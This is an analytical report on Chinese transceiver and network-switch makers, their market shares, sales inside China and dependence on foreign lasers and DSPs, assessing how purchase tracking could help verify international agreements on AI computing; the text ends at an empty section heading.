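# Chinese makers of optical transceivers and network switches, and how far they limit outside monitoring of China's AI computing

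## The network parts of an AI cluster and why a verifier would track them

AI developers train large models on clusters, in which thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend) work on a single job. Optical transceivers and network switches connect these chips. A transceiver is a small pluggable device that turns a chip's electrical signals into light for a glass fibre, and turns the light back at the other end. A switch directs data from one fibre to another. Chinese firms assemble most of the world's transceivers, while American firms lead in several of the chips inside transceivers and in the chips that run switches.

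Tracking transceivers and switches could help a verifier check compliance with an international agreement on AI. The verifier could be another state, an international body or an analyst working from open sources. If an agreement required states to report their large clusters, a state that wanted to hide one would still need these parts to build it, and its purchases might reveal the cluster. This method is harder to use in China because so much of the buying and selling can happen inside the country.

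### From one accelerator to another

An accelerator in an AI cluster may need numbers that another accelerator has just computed before it can continue. If the two chips share a rack, they can exchange data over short electrical links. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs this way. A separate network carries traffic between racks, using one of two common standards, InfiniBand or Ethernet.

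To reach another rack, a block of data first passes to a network card in the accelerator's server. The card sends it as an electrical signal across a circuit board to a cage in the front panel, where the transceiver sits. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts that cage 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip it serves. Even over this short distance, copper weakens the signal considerably at these speeds. The signal makes the same short trip in the switch, where NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives a loss of up to 22 decibels for a 200-gigabit channel. At 22 decibels, less than one percent of the signal's power arrives.

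The transceiver repairs the signal and converts it to light. The light then crosses 100 metres to 2 kilometres of fibre, losing another 4 to 6 decibels according to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026). A second transceiver, in the front of a switch, converts it back to an electrical signal. The switch chip reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out through another port and transceiver. In a network with three tiers of switches, the block may pass through five switches before it reaches the second accelerator.

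Training puts an unusual load on these links because the accelerators compute in lock-step. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip makers, explains that the slowest transfer sets the length of each round of communication, so one congested link can hold up a job on 100,000 GPUs. GPU servers also need more network ports, at least one for each GPU, while an ordinary web server needs only one. In the 2025 talk *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, Shainer, Nvidia's head of networking, compared a conventional data centre with one built for AI, each with 100,000 servers. The transceivers draw 2.3 megawatts in the conventional data centre and 40 megawatts in the AI one. The first has just under 140,000 transceivers and the second has 2.4 million, according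 to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet*.

### How many parts an accelerator needs

The usual layout is the fat tree, in which every tier of switches has as much capacity going up as going down. A current 51.2-terabit-per-second (51.2T) switch chip has 64 ports at 800 gigabits (800G). In the lowest tier, each switch uses 32 ports to connect to accelerators and 32 to connect to switches in the tier above. Three tiers of these switches connect 65,536 accelerators. Each accelerator accounts for one link at each tier, so if every link is optical, with a transceiver at each end, the network needs six transceivers per accelerator. It also needs 5,120 switches, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the same figure for a network of this size.

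Engineers can connect more GPUs with two tiers of switches by dividing each switch's capacity into more, slower ports. A switch chip's radix is the number of ports it offers at a given speed, and the same 51.2T chip that has 64 ports at 800G has 512 at 100G. Araujo and colleagues split each 800G network card into eight 100G connections and build eight parallel networks, which lets two tiers serve 131,072 GPUs. Their design needs three fifths as many switches as a three-tier network and two thirds as many optics, or four transceivers per accelerator instead of six. DeepSeek also used two tiers for the cluster that trained its V3 model, with 64-port 400G switches and eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand cards in each server. DeepSeek's design could have held 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over 2,000.

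Huawei's figures extend the range in both directions. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a conventional cluster of 100,000 accelerators uses roughly a million optical modules, or ten per accelerator. It also describes a Huawei design that connects neighbouring accelerators directly with electrical cable. It estimates that this design uses 93% fewer optical modules and 98% fewer high-radix switches than a full fat tree, and reduces training performance by at most 7%. The reduction in hardware is possible because about 97% of the traffic in the model analysed came from two ways of dividing the work that mostly involve accelerators close together.

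A large transceiver order shows a verifier that somebody is building something large, but the verifier may not have the wiring plan needed to tell how large. An order of 600,000 transceivers would fit 60,000 accelerators at Huawei's conventional ratio, 100,000 in a three-tier fat tree, or 150,000 in a two-tier one. In a mesh like Huawei's, the same order could serve many more.

### Inside the transceiver and the switch

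On the sending side of a transceiver, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the incoming electrical signal. A driver chip then strengthens it enough to operate a modulator, which imprints the data on a beam of laser light. On the receiving side, a detector turns the light into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the DSP recovers the bits. Connectors, lenses and a metal housing complete the module. Fast modules run several of these channels side by side. The conventional 1.6T transceiver in Shainer's talk, for example, has eight lasers.

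Transceivers combine a laser and a modulator in two main ways. An EML is a laser with a built-in modulator. A CW (continuous-wave) laser shines steadily into a silicon chip that does the modulating. Manufacturers make most lasers of both types from indium phosphide, a semiconductor, and far fewer factories can work with it than with silicon. A module maker that switches from EMLs to silicon therefore still needs scarce lasers. In *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, an analysis for the market research firm Yole Group, Vallo argues that the switch moves the bottleneck from EML chips to CW lasers, silicon-chip yield and packaging.

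In a switch, a chip forwards data, ports on the front panel hold the transceivers, and an operating system tells the chip where to send it. The operating system is the least useful part to track because one widely used system, SONiC, is open source, so using it leaves no sales record. The table lists leading makers, drawing on Vallo for the transceiver and on Araujo and colleagues for the network cards and switches.

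| Part | Kind of firm | Leading examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers and other optical components | Makers of compound-semiconductor chips | Coherent, Lumentum, Broadcom (US); Mitsubishi, Sumitomo (Japan) |
| DSPs | Chip designers that depend on advanced chip factories | Marvell, Broadcom, Cisco (US) |
| Drivers and amplifiers | Designers of high-speed analogue chips | Marvell (US) |
| Assembly, housing and testing of modules | High-volume module makers | Innolight, Eoptolink (China); Coherent (US) |
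| Switch chips | Chip designers | Broadcom, Nvidia (US) |
| Complete switches and their software | Equipment makers | Arista, Nvidia (US) |
| Network cards | Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) |

Two design changes could alter what a verifier can count. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) leave out the module's digital signal processor, a part whose market American firms dominate, and rely on the switch chip or accelerator to correct the signal. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) projects that LPO modules will be 25 to 50% more power-efficient, and Vallo sees them as suited to short, well-controlled links. Co-packaged optics convert the signal to light beside the switch chip, inside the same package. In Nvidia's version, one 102.4T switch replaces 64 separate transceivers, so buyers order switches with the optics built in instead of ordering transceivers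 separately. However, Yole's 2025 outlook expected no material effect on shipments of pluggable modules for three years.

A count of switches can also miss switch chips built into servers. Each server in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system has seven switch chips on its board, next to eight Ascend accelerators, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Buyers get these chips with the server and don't order them as network equipment.

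### Purchases as evidence of a hidden cluster

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that high-bandwidth connections are essential for training frontier models with current techniques. A state that assembles an undeclared cluster, meaning a group of connected accelerators that it has not reported under an agreement requiring it to, would therefore have to buy or make tens of thousands of transceivers and hundreds of switches, even if it had obtained the accelerators in secret. If a verifier learned of an order that large and could not match it to a declared data centre, the verifier would have grounds to ask what the parts were for.

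Tracking network parts would help most where other methods are weak. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, their list of policies includes tracking the production and location of AI chips but not tracking network parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes close, suggesting the use of customs data to track key components of large AI facilities.

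Nuclear inspectors have used purchases in this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the buyer stopped the deliveries after a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to be a secret reactor was destroyed. The purchase proved nothing by itself, but the documents contradicted Syria's explanation.

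Transceivers are much more common than reactor shielding, which weakens the parallel. Yole counted more than 55 million data-centre modules of 400G and above shipped in 2025, so the 600,000 needed for a 100,000-accelerator fat tree are about one percent of a year's supply. Ordinary cloud companies buy the same modules, so the verifier has to find an unexplained order within a very large legitimate trade.

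The scheme also assumes that the parts cross a border, where a customs office records them, or pass through a seller willing to report the sale. Procurement monitoring in the nuclear field developed around international purchases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers domestic purchases by giving national authorities complete records of AI hardware sales, to compare with the clusters that owners declare. This works against a company hiding a cluster from its government, but not against a government hiding one, because the government itself keeps the records.

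Tracking parts as they cross borders works much less well when a country makes its own. When a Chinese module maker sells to a Chinese data centre, no customs office sees the sale. The American DSP inside the module did cross a border, but it went to a factory that also exports on a large scale, and the DSP's maker may be unable to tell which modules stayed in China. A verifier would have to see the factory's books. The nuclear regime faced a related problem when Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s by using secret facilities. Governments responded with the Additional Protocols, which among other things oblige states to report domestic manufacture of relevant equipment such as centrifuges. No state has accepted a similar duty for network parts.

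### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How much China sells to the world is a separate question from how much it must import and what outsiders can see of sales inside China. People often conflate these questions when they treat China's strength in transceivers as evidence that outsiders could not monitor its AI computing.

A firm can lead world sales of finished modules while buying its best lasers and DSPs abroad, so its sales don't show whether it could do without foreign suppliers. Vallo describes the present position similarly, saying that American cloud companies need Chinese manufacturing scale and Chinese module makers need foreign DSPs, lasers and equipment.

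What China must import depends on its self-sufficiency, the ability to make a part in the needed volume without imports. The word is slippery, because a part can be Chinese at three levels:

- Design: a Chinese firm draws up the chip, though a foreign factory may produce it.
- Manufacture: the part comes out of a factory in China, though the machines and raw materials may be foreign.
- Equipment and materials: Chinese suppliers also provide the production machines, the wafers and the test instruments.

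Each level leaves a verifier with different evidence. If only the design is Chinese, a foreign factory can report how many chips it shipped. Once manufacturing moves to China, foreign suppliers can report only on machines and materials. One machine makes parts for many customers over several years, so a verifier can learn almost nothing about a particular cluster from its sale. If the equipment and materials are Chinese too, there are no foreign sellers to ask. Volume and quality matter at every level, and Vallo warns that an available laser may still fall short of what large data centres accept.

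Sales within China can still leave a public trace. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and finds universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted American AI chips. It also finds that buyers often bury such chips in large orders that cover many products and vendors. A transceiver costs far less than an accelerator and would be even easier to miss in such an order. In September, C4ADS (2026) judged that its findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the true volume, since it could count only chips named in the available documents and trade data.

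## Measuring China's share of the transceiver market

Chinese module makers publish far more about their business than Chinese data centres do. Several of the largest have listed their shares in Shenzhen or Hong Kong, or have applied to, and stock exchanges make them report revenue, often with a split by region. The companies rarely disclose who bought a particular module, but a verifier can use their accounts to learn the size of the industry and estimate roughly how much of its output stays in China.

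### Innolight and Eoptolink

Zhongji InnoLight (Innolight) earns more from transceivers than any other company. It works mainly from Suzhou, near Shanghai, and sells modules from 10G to 1.6T. Transceivers brought in 99% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its customers are mostly large cloud companies and firms that sell AI computing systems, and include Nvidia, according to China Daily's *Mainland's Innolight is said to confidentially file for $3b HK listing* (2026). A new customer usually inspects the factory and certifies both the supplier and the product before ordering, and Innolight then builds mainly to order. Its sales staff would therefore notice an unknown buyer who wanted 600,000 modules, even if nobody outside the company did.

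Innolight's revenue was 38.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 27.8 billion yuan ($4.17 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 172% on a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026) attributes the rise to shipments of 800G and 1.6T modules. The company has factories in mainland China (Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu), Taiwan and Thailand. It listed in Hong Kong in July 2026 and plans to spend about 30% of the proceeds on capacity. LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* estimates that this will add 50 million high-end modules a year within three years. By comparison, Yole counted 55 million modules of 400G and above across the whole industry in 2025.

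Eoptolink is younger and smaller. It was founded in 2008 and makes transceivers from 100G to 1.6T, according to The Bamboo Works' *Optical communications leader Eoptolink plans Hong Kong listing*. Its customers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom's least glamorous winner just filed for a $5bn listing* (2026). It also sells LPO modules, which have no DSP. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 10.9 billion yuan, 80% more than a year earlier but 13% less than in the second quarter, according to *猛赚38亿元，光模块龙头新易盛第三季度净利同比增61%、环比降19%* (文, 2026). Innolight's revenue grew by about 25% between the same two quarters, so one firm's results are a poor guide to the industry's output.

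### The smaller makers

Accelink, in Wuhan, is the next largest Chinese maker with recent results. Its third-quarter revenue rose 54% to 5.07 billion yuan and its profit doubled, according to 东方财富网's *Q3净利同比、环比双翻倍* (2026). HG Genuine, also in Wuhan, belongs to Huagong Tech, a laser company. Modules for data centres and related products have become Huagong's largest source of revenue, according to Zhang's *Huagong Tech eyes Hong Kong listing amid AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

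Hisense Broadband, in Qingdao, makes transceivers, some of its own laser chips, and the boxes that connect homes to fibre. Together these earned it 8.35 billion yuan in 2025. Its plants in Qingdao, Jiangmen, Thailand and the United States are designed to make 27.2 million transceivers a year. Although this capacity equals about half of Yole's world total, Hisense's share of that total is smaller, because many of its modules are slow ones for home broadband and telephone networks, which Yole doesn't count.

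Source Photonics began as a Californian company and later passed to Chinese owners. Crealights, in Beijing, is the smallest of the group and the most useful to a verifier, because it sells mainly inside China and reports its sales in detail. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of 798 million yuan and lost 118 million. Crealights Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes its thin margins partly to a lack of money for new production lines, which kept it from filling all the orders of some of its better-paying customers. The company listed in Hong Kong in June 2026 to raise money for more lines.

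Japanese and American companies once led the transceiver market, but many sold their businesses or left as Chinese rivals added cheaper capacity. Hitachi's former optical business, Opnext, merged into the American firm Oclaro in 2012. Lumentum bought Oclaro in 2018, and the next year it sold part of Oclaro's data-centre transceiver business to Cambridge Industries Group of Shanghai. Intel transferred its pluggable module line to the contract manufacturer Jabil in 2023.

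Innolight's history shows how quickly the change came. It planned a $100 million share sale on Nasdaq in 2015 but dropped the plan the following year, according to the encyclopaedia article *Zhongji Innolight*. A Shandong machinery company bought it in 2017, and by 2021 it ranked first in the world by revenue. Its 2026 share sale in Hong Kong raised $6.76 billion.

### Reading the share figures

Published estimates of the Chinese share differ mainly because they count different things. *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing* (Wei) cites two figures for Innolight from the company's prospectus. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives a third figure for Innolight and two for Chinese makers as a group. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts the share for China as a whole at 56%.

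| Figure | Whose share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Innolight | Revenue from optical interconnects of all kinds, 2025 | Wei |
| 28% | Innolight | High-speed data-centre modules only, 2025 | Wei |
| About 27% | Innolight | Revenue from data-centre modules, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60% | Chinese-owned makers | Revenue from data-centre modules | Counterpoint Research |
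| Nearly two-thirds | Chinese-owned makers | Number of modules | Counterpoint Research |
| 56% | China | Market share or manufacturing capacity | Martindale |

The three figures for Innolight are consistent because they cover markets of different sizes. Innolight's 2025 revenue was $5.3 billion, at that year's average rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. LightCounting, a market research firm that Innolight cites, estimates the whole optical interconnect market at $24.8 billion, which gives Innolight a 21% share. That total includes equipment for telephone and long-distance networks, where Innolight sells little. Counterpoint excludes those products, and its 27% figure implies a data-centre market of just under $20 billion. Counting only the faster data-centre modules raises the share to 28%.

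Crealights shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan puts its share at 0.8% of the world's transceiver revenue but 1.6% of revenue from modules for AI. It ranks seventeenth among all transceiver providers and twelfth among specialised ones.

Counterpoint's two figures for Chinese makers differ because one is a share of revenue and the other is a share of modules sold. If Chinese firms sold 65% of the modules for 60% of the revenue, their modules sold for about a fifth less on average than their rivals' did. They may charge less for the same product or sell more of the slower types. The unit share is the better starting point for estimating how many accelerators the modules could connect, though it counts a 100G module the same as a 1.6T one.

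Counterpoint is less clear about second place. Its summary lists Innolight and Eoptolink as the market leaders, but its text puts the American firm Coherent second, with 17%, and Eoptolink third. The same arithmetic as above would give Eoptolink, with revenue of 24.8 billion yuan, between 17 and 18% of the data-centre market. Coherent and Eoptolink are so close that a small change in what each firm's revenue includes could reverse their order.

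The 56% figure is the hardest to use. Martindale's article describes it as global market share in the headline but as manufacturing capacity in the line below. An American-owned factory in China adds to China's manufacturing capacity but not to Chinese firms' sales, and the reverse is true of a Chinese-owned factory in Thailand. The figure supports the general claim that China has more than half of this industry, but a verifier couldn't use it to calculate how many modules Chinese factories make.

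Total shipments are also growing so fast that any estimate soon goes out of date. Nearly 20 million modules of 400G and above shipped in the first quarter of 2026, up 145% from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Cignal AI in Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* (2026). Cignal AI expects shipments of 1.6T modules alone to pass 10 million in 2026. As the market grows, a large order becomes harder to pick out. At the first-quarter rate, the 600,000 modules needed to connect 100,000 accelerators in a fat tree would be about 0.75% of a year's shipments, compared with a little over 1% in 2025.

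### Where the modules go

Innolight sells most of its modules to American buyers. The United States provided 57.3% of its revenue in 2025 and 61.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026). The table compares these shares with sales in mainland China. Its full-year figures for 2025 come from Quartr's *Zhongji Innolight Co. (300308) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) and *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). They count all sales not made overseas as mainland sales.

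| Company and period | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Sold in mainland China (billion yuan) | Mainland share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight, first half of 2025 | 14.79 | 2.01 | 13.6% |
| Innolight, all of 2025 | 38.24 | 3.60 | 9.4% |
| Innolight, first half of 2026 | 41.78 | 2.16 | 5.2% |
| Eoptolink, all of 2025 | 24.84 | 0.95 | 3.8% |
| Crealights, first half of 2025 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 89.7% |
| Crealights, first half of 2026 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 87.6% |

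The share of a company's sales made in mainland China can be a misleading guide to how much it sells there. Innolight's mainland share fell by more than half in a year because its foreign sales tripled, but its mainland sales still rose by 7.7%. Although Innolight sells only a twentieth of its output in China, those sales are worth three times the mainland sales of Crealights, which sells nearly everything there. A verifier who watched only the makers that specialise in the Chinese market would miss a large supplier.

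Innolight's mainland revenue of 2.16 billion yuan gives a rough estimate of how many transceiver modules it sold in China. Some of that revenue came from other products, such as optical parts for cars. If all sales of those products were in China, about 1.74 billion yuan, or $260 million, would remain for transceivers. Cignal AI put first-quarter optical component revenue at $7.7 billion. Dividing that by the number of fast modules shipped gives at most about $400 a module. At that price, Innolight would have sold around 650,000 modules in China in six months, slightly more than a 100,000-accelerator fat tree needs. Some of the revenue will have come from slow modules for telephone networks, and Chinese cloud companies also use fast ones for ordinary computing, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

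Young, who writes about Chinese listed companies for Bamboo Works, points to capital spending as the reason mainland sales have grown so much more slowly than sales elsewhere. According to Innolight's interim report, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google had capital expenditure of $164.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 64.7 billion yuan (less than $10 billion) in the first quarter, up 18%. The comparison understates Chinese spending because it leaves out Huawei and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but the gap would still be wide if the Chinese figure were three times as large.

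Another explanation, from Counterpoint, is that US export controls keep the best accelerators from Chinese cloud companies, which therefore build less dense clusters that need only 100G and 400G modules. Counterpoint says foreign buyers provide more than 90% of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules. That is consistent with Innolight's accounts, but mainland customers are also buying 800G modules. Crealights earned 239 million yuan from 800G modules in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Its sales of all products outside mainland China were only 99 million yuan, so at least 140 million yuan of its 800G sales were to mainland customers. Innolight also reports rising deliveries of 800G modules to the largest Chinese cloud companies.

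Module makers' accounts may not include some Chinese demand. Huawei had 98.4% of China's 2025 market for scale-up optical links, which join accelerators so closely that they work as one machine, according to Frost & Sullivan data reported in Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Lightelligence, a Shanghai start-up, had 1.4%, and no other firm sold such links on a large scale. Huawei builds the links into its own systems, so a buyer would order a complete system, and the optics inside might not be counted in any company's transceiver sales.

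The wider Chinese market is less concentrated. Frost & Sullivan ranked Hisense Broadband third among specialised makers by transceiver sales in China in 2024, with 7.2% of revenue. Adding up the sales of a few listed companies would therefore give a minimum for the number of modules that stay in China, and the actual number may be much higher.

Regional sales figures are also limited because they record where the customer is, not where the module ends up. Crealights says it sorts its revenue by customer location. Its sales to Malaysia tripled in a year to 31 million yuan as customers built data centres there, but it is unclear from the accounts whether those customers were Malaysian, American or Chinese. About a third of Innolight's 2025 revenue came from countries other than China and the United States, and some of the modules sold there may have gone to factories that assemble servers and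 switches for shipment elsewhere.

### Factories in Thailand

Both leading firms have built factories in Thailand, largely to protect their American sales from tariffs and trade disputes. Counterpoint says final assembly, optical alignment and testing for US customers often happen in Southeast Asia. Eoptolink opened the second phase of its Thai plant in 2025. Innolight was raising output at its Thai plant in early 2026, according to CMB International's *Innolight (300308 CH)* (2026).

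Chinese firms also make transceivers in Thailand and Taiwan, so a module's country of origin may differ from its maker's nationality. Customs offices generally assign origin by the place where a product last went through substantial manufacturing. A module that Innolight finishes in Thailand can therefore enter the United States as a Thai product, even if some of the earlier work took place in Suzhou. As a result, trade statistics understate what Chinese firms sell. A verifier who relied on company accounts would overestimate what factories in China can make, because the accounts also include Thai and Taiwanese output.

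Ownership is mixed as well. Innolight (中际旭创) pays for much of its overseas expansion through TeraHop, a Singapore company in which it holds a 67.7% stake, according to its stock-exchange filing *关于控股孙公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025). Investment arms of Singapore and Abu Dhabi joined Innolight in a $517 million share issue. A rule on "Chinese transceivers" would have to specify whether it covered modules made in China or modules made by Chinese-controlled firms. Counterpoint expects that American restrictions based on the parent company's ownership could also cover the Thai plants.

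The mainland plants matter more than those in Thailand for finding an undeclared cluster in China, because a module made in Thailand would have to pass through Thai and Chinese customs before reaching the cluster. Innolight credits the growth of its domestic sales to the capacity of its subsidiary in Chengdu. Crealights keeps all its fixed assets on the mainland.

### What the industry could supply at home

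A large share of the world market gives China production lines and skilled engineers that could serve its own data centres. Counterpoint compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, because Innolight's advantage comes from doing precise work at very high volume. Innolight's engineers have to align parts to within nanometres, remove heat and keep the number of faulty modules low. Counterpoint estimates that Western makers could not replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within one to two years.

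Modules are also fairly standardised, so a production line that makes 800G modules for an American cloud company could make them for a Chinese one. In the first half of 2026, Innolight's foreign sales were about 18 times its sales in mainland China, so it could have doubled its mainland sales by redirecting little more than a twentieth of its foreign ones. Foreign customers might not notice, because growth in sales could cover the extra modules for a hidden cluster without any customer losing a delivery. Innolight's revenue rose by 5.5 billion yuan between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than twice its mainland sales for the whole of the first half. If American restrictions reduced foreign orders, the makers would have spare production lines and a strong reason to look for buyers in China.

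The capacity in Thailand is harder to redirect unnoticed, and the mainland lines can run only while parts keep arriving. Innolight says that chips usually make up more than half the material cost of a fast module, and that the electrical chips for speeds of 200G and above, including the DSP, come mainly from foreign companies. It has signed multi-year supply agreements and reserved suppliers' capacity, which it would have less need to do if it could easily buy these chips in China. Each additional module it sells, whether to an American or a Chinese customer, requires more chips.

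## Testing self-sufficiency in lasers and signal-processing chips

Lasers and signal-processing chips (DSPs) are among the hardest parts of a fast transceiver for Chinese module makers to buy at home. But one Chinese company, Yuanjie, is already among the world's largest suppliers of CW lasers, which shine steadily into a silicon chip that modulates the light. Chinese EMLs, which modulate the light themselves, are about a generation behind the best foreign ones, and the leading module makers still rely on American DSPs. Of these parts, foreign suppliers could tell a verifier the most about DSPs.

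### From announcement to volume

A Chinese part can replace an import only if a factory mass-produces a version that runs at the speed per lane (the data rate of one channel) the module needs. The yield, or share of chips that work, must be high enough to sell them at a reasonable price, and a large module maker or cloud company must have approved the part. Even then, the factory may depend on foreign machines or materials. Companies often publicise a new design long before they can show that it meets any of these conditions.

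An announcement shows at most that engineers have a working design. A sample shows that the factory can make some good chips, but the engineers may have picked them from a wafer on which most chips failed. Volume shipments are much stronger evidence, because customers have tested the part and the maker can produce it at a price they will pay. Laser customers that like the samples usually place a small trial order, and order large quantities only after several successful production runs.

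In a single press release, the American DSP maker Marvell (2026) reported that its Ara DSP for 1.6T modules, introduced in 2024, was shipping in mass volume, while four newer DSPs were shipping only as samples. A verifier would have been wrong to count those four as available supply.

Sellers also have reasons to sound optimistic. Yuanjie's shares fell more than 30% over three trading days in October 2026, and the company published a voluntary profit forecast on the evening of the third day, according to *三日跌超30%！源杰科技连夜报喜* (黄, 2026). The forecast may well be accurate, but audited sales and customers' own accounts are better evidence than a company's statements about products it is still developing.

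### Why CW lasers are easier to make than EMLs

An EML combines a laser and a modulator on one piece of indium phosphide. The modulator blocks more of the laser's light as the voltage applied to it rises. The two parts need different crystal layers because the laser's layers have to emit light of a chosen wavelength, while the modulator's have to stay transparent to that light until the voltage rises. A factory can grow the laser's layers first, etch them away from part of the wafer and grow the modulator's layers in the gap. Defects at the joint can weaken the light or shorten the chip's life.

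Higher speeds make the design harder. A 100G lane carries about 53 billion symbols a second, each encoding two bits as one of four brightness levels. A 200G lane carries about 106 billion, which leaves less than ten trillionths of a second for each. The modulator stores a little electric charge, which slows its response. Engineers can shorten the modulator to reduce the charge, but it then absorbs less light, which makes the four levels harder to tell apart.

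A CW laser only has to produce a strong, steady beam. It still needs precise crystal growth, but the fast switching happens in the silicon chip, which an ordinary chip factory can make. One CW laser can feed several lanes. A 400G module typically needs four EMLs or two CW lasers, and a 1.6T module needs eight EMLs or four CW lasers. The CW laser has to be powerful because much of its light is lost on the way into and through the silicon. Current modules use lasers of 50, 70 or 100 milliwatts (mW).

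The industry is moving towards the type of laser that China makes best. CIC, a consultancy that Yuanjie paid for a market study, estimates that modules with silicon modulators took 38% of the data-centre optics market in 2025 and forecasts that they will take 64% by 2030.

China can also make the silicon chip. In 2025 Crealights, the Beijing module maker that sells mainly inside China, began mass production of modules containing silicon chips of its own design. Large Chinese chip factories make these chips on the same 12-inch production lines as ordinary electronics, which Frost & Sullivan estimates costs 30 to 40% less than having them made abroad. Several large Chinese cloud companies have bought the modules, so the design has passed customer approval. Such a module could combine a Chinese laser with a Chinese silicon chip and still need a foreign DSP.

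### Yuanjie's rise in CW lasers

Yuanjie, based in Shaanxi province, provides the best evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency in any of these parts. It sold 225,000 laser chips for data centres in 2023, 2.3 million in 2024 and 17.7 million in 2025, when their average price was 22 yuan (about $3). Most of those sold in 2025 were CW lasers. Yuanjie designs the chips, grows their crystal layers, and processes and tests them in its own factories, so both design and manufacture are Chinese.

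Yuanjie's position depends on the type of laser, according to 2025 figures from the consultancy CIC. CIC does not name the other companies, but its descriptions fit the ones in the table. The figures cover lasers for modules of 400G and above, excluding those that a company makes for its own modules.

| Supplier | Share of all fast lasers (EML and CW) | Share of CW lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Lumentum (US) | 33.0% | 11.1% |
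| Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | 23.0% | 31.7% |
| Broadcom (US) | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Coherent (US) | 5.2% | Below 5.0% |
| Yuanjie (China) | 4.3% | 23.6% |

Yuanjie has grown quickly since then. 黄 reports that its revenue was 601 million yuan in 2025 and 925 million in the first half of 2026, and that it forecast 650 to 700 million for the third quarter. The company attributes the growth mainly to CW lasers.

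Customers have also clearly approved Yuanjie's chips. Its direct customers include module makers that together sold more than 80% of the world's transceivers in 2025, and one of them provided 53% of Yuanjie's revenue that year. Its yield is harder to judge. Yuanjie kept about 56% of its 2025 revenue after production costs, which would be difficult if most of its chips failed, but a shortage of lasers also lets it charge more.

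These volumes are large compared with what one cluster needs. A fat-tree network for 100,000 accelerators would use 600,000 modules. At four CW lasers per module, it would need 2.4 million lasers, less than 14% of the data-centre lasers that Yuanjie sold in 2025.

Yuanjie's 70 and 100 mW lasers were already shipping in bulk in October 2026, while those of 120 mW and above were in testing with customers, according to 中财网's *源杰科技CW放量盈利跃升 光芯片高景气驱动业绩爆发* (2026), which summarised brokers' research. The company itself was more cautious, saying in 每日经济新闻's *源杰科技：120mW等目前正在开发、进展顺利* (2026) that the 120 mW laser was still in development and only the 300 mW class was in customer testing. It hoped to ship both in volume in 2027. Ordinary pluggable modules don't need lasers of 120 mW and above. Buyers want them for co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts inside the switch chip's package, and near-packaged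 optics, which put them beside it.

Yuanjie used 90% of its production capacity in 2025, so further growth requires new lines. In an October 2026 notice, the company said it expected the first machines for its second-phase plant to arrive soon and production to begin around the turn of the year. It also plans a 4.3 billion yuan factory that will take two years to build (Tang, *China's Yuanjie Jumps on USD637.5 Million Plan to Boost Laser Chip Capacity*). Yuanjie has not disclosed which lasers this factory will make or how many, so the plan is weak evidence about future supply.

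### Chinese EMLs

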